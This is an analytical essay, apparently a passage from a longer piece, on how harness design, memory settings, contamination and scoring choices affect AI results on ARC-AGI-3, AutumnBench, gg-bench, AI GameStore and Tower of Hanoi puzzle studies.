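Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two weeks earlier. It also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra came close to the maximum score less than six weeks later.

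Many smaller models still score near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can find a rule in prepared examples evidently can't always find one by experiment, although an unsuitable harness may account for part of the gap.

### Why ARC Prize refused special harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize ran every commercial model with the same prompt and no custom software. As The Decoder explains, the foundation wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task.

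On a variant of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

The Decoder concludes that custom strategies don't transfer to unfamiliar games. That may be right, but two games are weak evidence. Few people finished bp35 either, but most got well past the early levels, so a score of 0% is still a serious failure.

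The tr87 result also counts against the standard test. Either Opus 4.6 could learn the game's rules and the standard set-up hid this, or the harness did much of the problem-solving. The score doesn't show which is true.

Elaborate help wasn't always useful. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three leading competition entries at the end of June. The winner, Tufa Labs' The Duck, let a model write and run Python code while playing, as the Duke harness did. Tufa Labs found that its small open model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

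### OpenAI's two settings

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the standard harness had made its models forget what they were doing, and identified two causes.

The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time.

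The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 past screens. In ka59, the median successful player needs about 28 moves for level 1, so a model playing at that pace would begin to lose its record of level 1 soon after starting level 2. This matters because later levels depend on rules that players learn in earlier ones.

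OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

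OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The model therefore came much closer to that average with its memory intact than it did in its official result of 7.8%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and with Sol's own 7.8%. Neither comparison is valid, because the 38.3% comes from the public games and the other two scores come from the semi-private ones. The settings tripled Sol's score on the public games, but these figures don't show whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the same games.

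ARC Prize had already changed its standard prompt once. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, its staff noticed in June that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original prompt differently from other models. In the new prompt, ARC Prize invited models to carry notes forward.

Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he would allow general settings available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

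### Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
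| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

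But Constantin's title is an overstatement. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July, and the model scored only 38.3% on the public games. The adapter lets a model access its earlier work, which helps only if that work was good.

The row for no reasoning effort is the hardest to explain. At that setting, there should be little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps it reasoned more in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

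The differences between the adapter scores are too small to interpret. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the 1.3-point difference between high and maximum effort could easily be due to chance.

### Game knowledge and memory

A harness can also include instructions for playing the games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a test by Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% on the public games without manuals. It scored 96.42% after reading manuals that an agent based on GPT-5.6 had written about the same games, and its output fell from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000.

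The second score shows that Gemini can follow a good manual, but it is almost no evidence that Gemini can discover a game's rules. Agno labels the GPT-5.6 agent's 100% score "warm", which suggests that this agent also began with notes from earlier play.

Preserving a model's reasoning differs from giving it game knowledge, such as a manual, because the model gets back only what it worked out for itself in the current game. A manual raises the pass rate of a model that hasn't learned the concept, so a high score with one is weak evidence that the model has learned it. The standard harness mostly makes low scores hard to interpret, because it takes away the model's memory, which lowers the pass rate of a model that has learned the concept.

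Memory could somewhat help a model that lacks the concept by letting it keep track of everything it has tried. But the scoring formula and the move limit leave little room for slow trial and error.

People in the baseline study also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter matches the human test better in this respect than the standard harness does. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. Choosing good notes is a skill, but a model can lack it and still be able to learn what a button does.

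The two kinds of help can overlap if memory lasts beyond one attempt. Karten and colleagues have moved their self-editing harness from Pokémon to ARC-AGI-3. If the harness starts each game empty, it contains only what the model learned in that game, but if a tester loads it with material from an earlier attempt at the same game, the model starts with instructions for playing it.

The adapter makes concepts harder to study because it preserves the model's private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read. Testers therefore know less about how the model reached its best scores.

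### Evidence that Astra learned the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A lucky win with a false theory, like Opus 4.7's in ka59, can't explain this result, because a player with a false theory would soon waste moves or get stuck in the later levels.

Astra needed less experience than people but cost more. Its adapter runs cost more than $300 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

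The notes that Astra carried forward are more direct evidence. It invented a compact notation for objects, controls and plans. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each step is a colour and the second is a length. Another note lists the screen coordinates of each control, including the one that rotates a part. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

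These examples mostly describe the state of one level or a plan for finishing it. Still, planning to retract one piece before shortening another requires some idea of what the controls do and how the pieces interact.

Astra's notes are also stronger evidence of how it chose its moves than the rules Beger and colleagues collected for grid puzzles, which a model might have written without using them. The standard harness doesn't carry private reasoning forward, so Astra had to rely on its notes and the visible record to continue a plan. Researchers could test whether Astra used a note by changing it, for example by swapping the coordinates of two controls, and checking whether its next moves change to match. Li and colleagues made similar edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

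However, ARC Prize chose which examples to publish and doesn't report how often Astra's notes were wrong. Beger and colleagues classified every rule they could, so they could report how common unintended rules were.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then wrote others for combat and for the guards' patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Such programs are easier to check than explanations in words, because anyone can run them on a new position and see whether their predictions are right. But people in the baseline study had no code tools, and ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

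### Closed games and possible practice

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability.

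One reason is that the games are small and closed. Their rules involve no chance, so a player can often learn what a button does in a given situation by pressing it once. Each level also has a fixed goal. Outside games, the same action may have different results on different days, and people often have to decide what the goal should be.

Astra may also have been trained on similar games, as ARC Prize believes earlier models were with the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's technical paper, describes a simple way to do this. A model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating the process can produce millions of examples.

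The same method could work for small games, because a program can check whether a player has won. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's full training data, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI used a similar method. They can't tell from Astra's low move counts, because a player might need few moves either because it learns fast or because it has met the same mechanic many times before.

ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. If models do much better on the public games and the gap then narrows, the semi-private ones may have leaked or become too familiar. This check no longer works once a model scores nearly 100% on both sets. The foundation's technical paper and June announcement describe the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. The scores of two earlier models suggest that the public games are easier,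 at least for models. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%.

Like the grid puzzles, the semi-private games could leak through the servers of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests. Astra's 12 published runs alone sent the set to OpenAI 12 times. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some may leak over time.

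The December competition's private games don't go through those servers. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and Fields Model came second, both using systems that run offline. A leak through a commercial model's servers therefore probably doesn't explain their scores, though practice on similar games still could. Researchers can also examine these open-source systems much more closely than they can examine Astra.

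Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%. The 72.56% isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' results, which come from different held-out games.

There is some evidence that the held-out games differ from the public ones, as intended. The developer of the third-placed June entry found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well. The two sets of results would probably have agreed more closely if practice on the public games had been enough to do well on the held-out ones.

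### Separating model failures from harness failures

The effect of the harness depends on the model. The adapter adds about 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score and about 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. If Claude Fable 5.2's listed score also comes from the adapter, Fable gains about 16 points and goes from leading Astra by 11 points in the standard harness to trailing it by two.

The best of these three models scores 31 points higher than the worst in the standard harness, but less than three points higher with the adapter. All three score close to the maximum with the adapter, so the games are no longer hard enough to separate them, and the small gap is not evidence that they learn equally well.

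Rodionov (October 2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, built an agent around OpenAI's Codex coding tool and ran it unchanged on ARC-AGI-3, on a set of mazes and on a set of practical command-line tasks. A second version changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then resumed the conversation and reminded the agent of the goal, without giving advice about the game.

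Rodionov tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort each. The new instruction raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score in all four cases, by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points. It also helped in seven of eight maze comparisons, but its effects on the command-line tests were small and mixed.

Both versions still did worse than an agent Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3, although that agent supplied no extra rules or solutions. It mainly organised the work by level and attempt, and managed restarts. Rodionov then made one change to the general agent, using a script instead of the model to restart the level whenever the game ended. The game's description already explained when to restart, so the script added no new information, but it closed about 34% to 60% of the gap.

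Much of the apparent difference in learning therefore came from how well the models managed routine operations. A model that understands a puzzle can still lose points by handling a restart badly. The study doesn't show exactly why the changes helped. The new instruction also raised token costs, so extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

More experience didn't always help either. In the maze experiments, Rodionov gave the agents seven tutorial mazes before the test maze. GPT-5.5 did worse after the tutorials at both levels of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at the lower level, but the effects at the higher level were small and mixed. A record of earlier play helps only if the model can pick out what applies to the new situation.

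In a larger test, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran each of four models in each of four general-purpose harnesses. The benchmarks covered practical work, such as repairing software and handling tasks that last several simulated days. Some additional systems and conditions brought the total to 52,168 runs in 111 settings. None of the benchmarks was a game, but the method would work for games too.

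Zhang and colleagues recorded whether each run ended normally with a result the evaluator could score, separately from whether that result was correct. Suppose two systems each solve 40% of their tasks, but one ends normally with a scorable result in 45% of its runs and the other in 95%. The first fails mostly by crashing or not submitting its work, while the second fails mostly by submitting wrong answers. They get the same completion score, but only the second system's failures provide much evidence about which tasks the model can't do.

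Researchers found that the best harness varied with the model and the benchmark. The harness that gave a model its highest task score was sometimes not the one in which its runs ended normally most often. There may be no harness that brings out every model's ability equally well, so giving every model the same interface doesn't guarantee a fair comparison of what they have learned.

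## AutumnBench: testing what was learned after play ends

An ARC-AGI-3 score combines how well a player works out a game's rules with how well it then plays. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the first more directly in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*. In their benchmark, AutumnBench, a player explores a small world with no goal and no score. The player is then scored only on a separate test that depends on how that world works.

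### One world, three tests

AutumnBench has 43 worlds, each a grid of coloured cells, usually 16 by 16. Some resemble Atari games or strategy games such as Nim, and others imitate growing plants or building sandcastles. Seventeen of the worlds involve chance. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, wait for a step, or reset the world to its starting state. The player knows which type of test will follow, but not the exact question, and decides when to stop exploring.

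Each world has three tests, for a total of 129. Warrier and colleagues illustrate their programming language with a treasure hunt, and some invented questions about this game show how the tests work. The player uses the arrow keys to move a grey probe around a five-by-five grid. A blue bar along the top shows the approximate distance to the nearest treasure. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold.

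- In the prediction test, the player steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the later frames. Suppose the recording ends with the probe beside a gold treasure and the top row hidden. The player has to choose what is under the mask from six options, and someone who knows what the bar means will choose the short bar.
- In the planning test, the player sees a picture of part of the grid and has to make the real grid match it, without resetting. The picture might show a short bar, which the player can produce by moving the probe next to a treasure.
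- In the change-detection test, the player returns to the world, and one rule changes partway through. Perhaps the bar starts to grow as the probe approaches a treasure. The player has to identify the first step at which the world broke its old rules.

Change detection is the most direct test of whether a player has learned the rules. A player who has learned only a series of moves that reaches a goal has little reason to notice that the bar now behaves differently. But the change happens only when a condition is met, so even a player who knows the rules perfectly may never trigger it.

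The prediction and planning tests are scored pass or fail. In change detection, a late answer earns partial credit and an answer given before the change earns nothing. The formula penalises late answers lightly. If the change happens at step 20, a player who chooses step 40 gets about 71%, and even an extremely late answer gets about 20%.

All three tests use only the player's behaviour, so they work on people and on closed models. The probes researchers used to find a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, by contrast, need access to a model's activations.

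### Scores, and what chance would give

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and had 20 of them attempt each test. The first version of the paper covered Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The version presented in 2026, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, covers five models. Warrier and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether the tests would be easy for a newer model. Each model attempted each test once.

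| Player | Prediction | Planning | Change detection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% | 15.7% |

Warrier and colleagues calculated the human score of 90.2% from the 80th-percentile score on each test, rather than the average, to allow for people who made little effort. A pass-or-fail test therefore counts as a full human success even if only five of the 20 people pass it. People probably did much better than the 2025 models, but the table doesn't show how much better a typical person did.

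The planning scores are weaker evidence of learning than they look. A program that pressed buttons at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the five earlier models. It probably took many more steps than the models did, so the models didn't necessarily plan worse than chance. Random play always succeeded in nine worlds, so success in those worlds is almost no evidence that a player knows the rules. In the treasure hunt, too, a player who wandered around would soon produce a short bar by accident.

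Guessing would get about seven of the 43 prediction tests right (16.7%). Opus 4.6 got 19, too many to be explained by luck. The two Gemini models each got 11, which could easily be chance.

Low scores in change detection came largely from answering too early or not answering. Any late answer earns at least about 20%, so Claude 4 Sonnet, which averaged 9.5%, must have scored zero on more than half of these tests.

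The prediction and planning tests rank the six models in roughly the same order, but the correlation between the planning and change-detection rankings is about zero. If all three tests measured how well a model had learned the rules, their rankings should be similar. Six models provide only weak evidence, but the difference is a reason to report the three scores separately.

A player can also know the rules and still fail. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had each world's actual program and could simulate it without limit. It did significantly worse than people on all three types of test. In planning, it searched only ten moves ahead. In worlds that involve chance, even a perfect simulator can't predict exactly what will happen next. A failed AutumnBench test is therefore weak evidence that a player has the rules wrong.

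Opus 4.6 has a higher overall score than the models originally tested, although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better at change detection. No later model appears to have a published score. The 39.9% is probably well below what the best models could get now, because later models have far surpassed Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3. Results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, also suggest progress. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games in a basic harness at maximum effort. In one of those games, the player tests strings of characters against a hidden rule and then classifies new strings, which is much like having an AutumnBench test built into the game.

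### How people and models explored

People often used resets to run small experiments, and they tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Repeating the same moves with one change is a good way to find out what that change does. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, the moves before and after a reset had an average similarity of 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the five earlier models. Claude 4 Sonnet did not use the reset button at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.

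Models also seldom waited to see what would happen. In one world, a blue cell moves around by itself. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys and concluded that the left key moved the cell right and that the other three moved it left. Its notes from this phase don't mention waiting, which would have shown that the cell moved without any key press. The recording in the prediction test then showed this. Claude noticed the contradiction but chose its final answer by matching the options to places where the recording showed clicks.

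These habits don't fully explain the scores. Of the five earlier models, o3 repeated itself least after a reset but had the highest overall score. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people, yet it scored only 25.6% overall. Since it had seen most of the rules in action, much of its difficulty must have been in drawing the right conclusions or using them in the test. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that better use of resets would raise a model's score.

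The interface may also have affected the results. People saw a moving picture, while models read each grid as lists of colour words. On 24 of the tests, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt but 6% after Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool rewrote it. The sample is too small to tell how much of that gap is due to chance.

### New games that still score the play

AutumnBench follows criteria that Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. They wanted to test models on varied games that are easy for people to grasp and have unfamiliar underlying rules, not just new levels. They also objected that most tests measure how well a player performs and not how it builds and revises its world model.

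Two other benchmarks use new games but still score the play.

| Benchmark | Source of the games | What the player knows at the start | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutumnBench | Written for the benchmark | Controls and type of test | Answers in a separate test |
| gg-bench | Written by OpenAI's o1 | Full rules and legal moves | Wins against a trained opponent |
| AI GameStore | Adapted from popular games | Game description and controls | Points in two minutes of play |

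To build gg-bench, the benchmark in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for them. They trained agents on each game through self-play, then discarded games that didn't work or in which no agent could reliably beat another. That left 126 games. In each, a language model played 30 matches against the weaker of two trained agents. The stronger agents won an average of 91% of their matches against these opponents, so the games are beatable.

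Models that answered without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 10% of their matches. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31% to 36%. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

The game Isolation shows how a player could win without knowing the rules properly. Two players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one that either player has claimed. A player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. The mirrored move is always legal, so the first player never has to know why some squares are forbidden. Even without this strategy, a model in gg-bench doesn't need to know why, because every prompt lists the legal moves.

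*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is based on 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked well. They keep 90% of the games private.

The study had 106 people play ten games each, for two minutes per game, and tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The game paused every second so that the model could choose its next actions. The best models scored about 8% of the human median.

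The 8% figure is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply, so it doesn't mean that the models were about a twelfth as good as people at every game. Ying and colleagues count a score of zero as 1%, so a model that matched the median person in 65 of 100 games and scored zero in the other 35 would get only 20% overall. The tested models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the rest.

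AI GameStore also provides little evidence about how well models discover rules, because they receive a description of each game. The researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required players to work out hidden rules, and the average was 0.52.

In all of these benchmarks, a new game prevents a model from recalling a solution to that exact game, but does less to prevent it from using what it knows about similar ones. AI GameStore's versions are deliberately close to the originals, and people rated their mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity. A model trained on a strategy guide to the original may therefore have a large advantage. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) identifies the same problem in tests of learning from experience, many of which use settings whose rules a model may already know from training.

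A model can win even a completely unfamiliar game by acting on a false theory of its rules, as Opus 4.7 did when it cleared the first level of ka59. A separate test of the rules could expose the mistake.

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a "Gardner test" of rule-following. The test reveals a game's rules in plain English only when play begins, and a model fails if it breaks a single rule. This would catch a model that relies on habits from a familiar game. But the model would not have to discover anything, and its score would still depend on how it plays.

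### What the test questions might reward

A prediction test can penalise a player for missing details that don't matter. In the treasure hunt, someone who knows that a shorter bar means a closer treasure can find all the treasure without learning how inaccurate the reading is. If two of the six options showed short bars that differed by one cell, that player might choose the wrong one. Test designers therefore have to decide which details belong to the concept, as in the maze experiment with the yellow gem.

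A model can also predict a game accurately and still play it poorly. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, a model writes the rules it has discovered as a program, and the harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Schema on the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, with and without a tool for planning ahead. Without the tool, the model's program passed all 252 checks at the start of level 5, but the model needed 233 moves to finish the level. With the tool, it needed 65. A prediction test would have missed this weakness, and someone looking only at action efficiency could have concluded that the model didn't know the rules.

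*ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) warns that if a test measures how closely a predicted picture matches the real one, a model can score well by copying whatever stays the same. Suppose one coloured cell moves one space on a 16-by-16 grid. A model that predicts no change gets 254 of the 256 cells right, or 99%, even though it missed the move. AutumnBench avoids this problem by offering six options, only one of which is correct.

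A model can still practise the format. *AdaExploreBench* (2026), in which players probe a hidden rule before making decisions, uses four families of rules, such as weighted sums and minimums. A model that had practised on many examples would only have to work out which family it was facing and estimate the numbers in the rule. AutumnBench's worlds are more varied, but its programming language is public, so a developer could generate thousands of similar worlds with questions and answers. Warrier and colleagues keep some problems private, but as with ARC's private puzzles, that doesn't prevent a model from practising on similar ones.

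Practice could make a model better at learning new worlds by teaching it to wait, reset and change one thing at a time. It could also teach the model how wrong options tend to look. Testers could check for this second effect by giving the prediction questions to a model that hasn't explored the world. If it scored much higher than 16.7%, either the options or the recording must be revealing the answer. The recording could do so, since Claude 4 Sonnet learned from it that the blue cell could move by itself.

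## Tower of Hanoi and the Potemkin study: knowing a rule and applying it

A player can know a game's rules exactly and still play badly, as happened with the AutumnBench agent that had each world's actual program. In the best-known dispute about this problem, language models failed at large versions of Tower of Hanoi in 2025, and researchers disagreed about whether the models lacked the rule or knew it but made mistakes applying it.

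The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg, largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The aim is to rebuild the stack on the third peg.

The solution is short to state. To move a stack of $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other $n-1$ on top of it. The solver moves each smaller stack in the same way, down to a single disk. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one:

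$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023. Someone who knows the rule has very little to work out at each move, but has to get a lot of moves right.

### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the team could make harder without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, they added disks.
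- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had most of their token budget left.

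Models given the solution algorithm in the prompt still failed at about the same puzzle size, in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues treat this as a further limitation, because following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. But it also suggests that lack of the rule wasn't why the models failed, since supplying it should then have helped.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web. If so, some of the model's success on Tower of Hanoi came from recalling solutions in its training data.

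### Were the puzzles fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that long solutions can exceed the limit on a model's output. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a solution for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not 13 (81,910). Eight disks need only 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't directly explain failures there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

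Stopping early explains why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why a move in it is wrong. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves into the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. They later removed the unsolvable cases and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs.

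*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble with a two-seat boat, or with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but struggled with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can escort each of the others across in turn, which takes 99 trips over and 98 back, all following one pattern. This plan doesn't work with a three-seat boat, which can't carry two pairs at once. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

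Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two others nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the program takes only a few lines and is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues had disallowed code for that reason. A correct program shows that a model can produce the rule in one form, but it's weak evidence of understanding because the model could have memorised the program.

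To test the output-limit argument directly, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Even with these shorter answers, it began to fail at around eight disks. The test doesn't show that Gemini lacked the rule, because it still had to get every move right and work out again, at each request, how far through the solution it was. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. This is much like the harness problems in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3.

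### One slip in a thousand moves

Suppose a solver knows the rule but occasionally slips, and gets each move right with probability $p$. If slips are independent and the solver never corrects them, it finishes $n$ disks with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. For ten disks and 99.9% accuracy per move:

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

| Disks | Moves | Finishes at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
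| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% | 66% |

All three solvers know the same rule. At ten disks, an all-or-nothing score makes one look excellent and another hopeless.

Someone might think it equally likely that a solver knows the rule and gets 99.9% of its moves right, or that it doesn't know the rule and never finishes ten disks. A single failure lowers the probability that it knows the rule only from 50% to 39%. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, because a solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would almost never fail 25 times out of 25. A solver with 99% accuracy nearly always would. A score of zero over 25 runs therefore shows that a model's accuracy is below 99.9%, but we can't tell from it whether the model makes one mistake in 100 moves or doesn't know the rule at all.

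Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random word choice, and it still collapsed at eight disks. Random word choice is therefore an unlikely cause, but slips could still be one, since a system with no randomness can make errors.

The real errors don't fit a constant rate, though, because something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake with ten disks came after about 100 moves, its accuracy was roughly 99% per move. At that rate, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time, but it solved it almost every time. With 12 disks, it made its first mistake sooner, before move 50, although the rule is the same.

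### Why long runs go wrong

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for a plan. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But without extended reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

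Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models didn't. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer, about twice as many as ten disks need, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Adding numbers is simpler than tracking disks on three pegs, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve the ten-disk puzzle.

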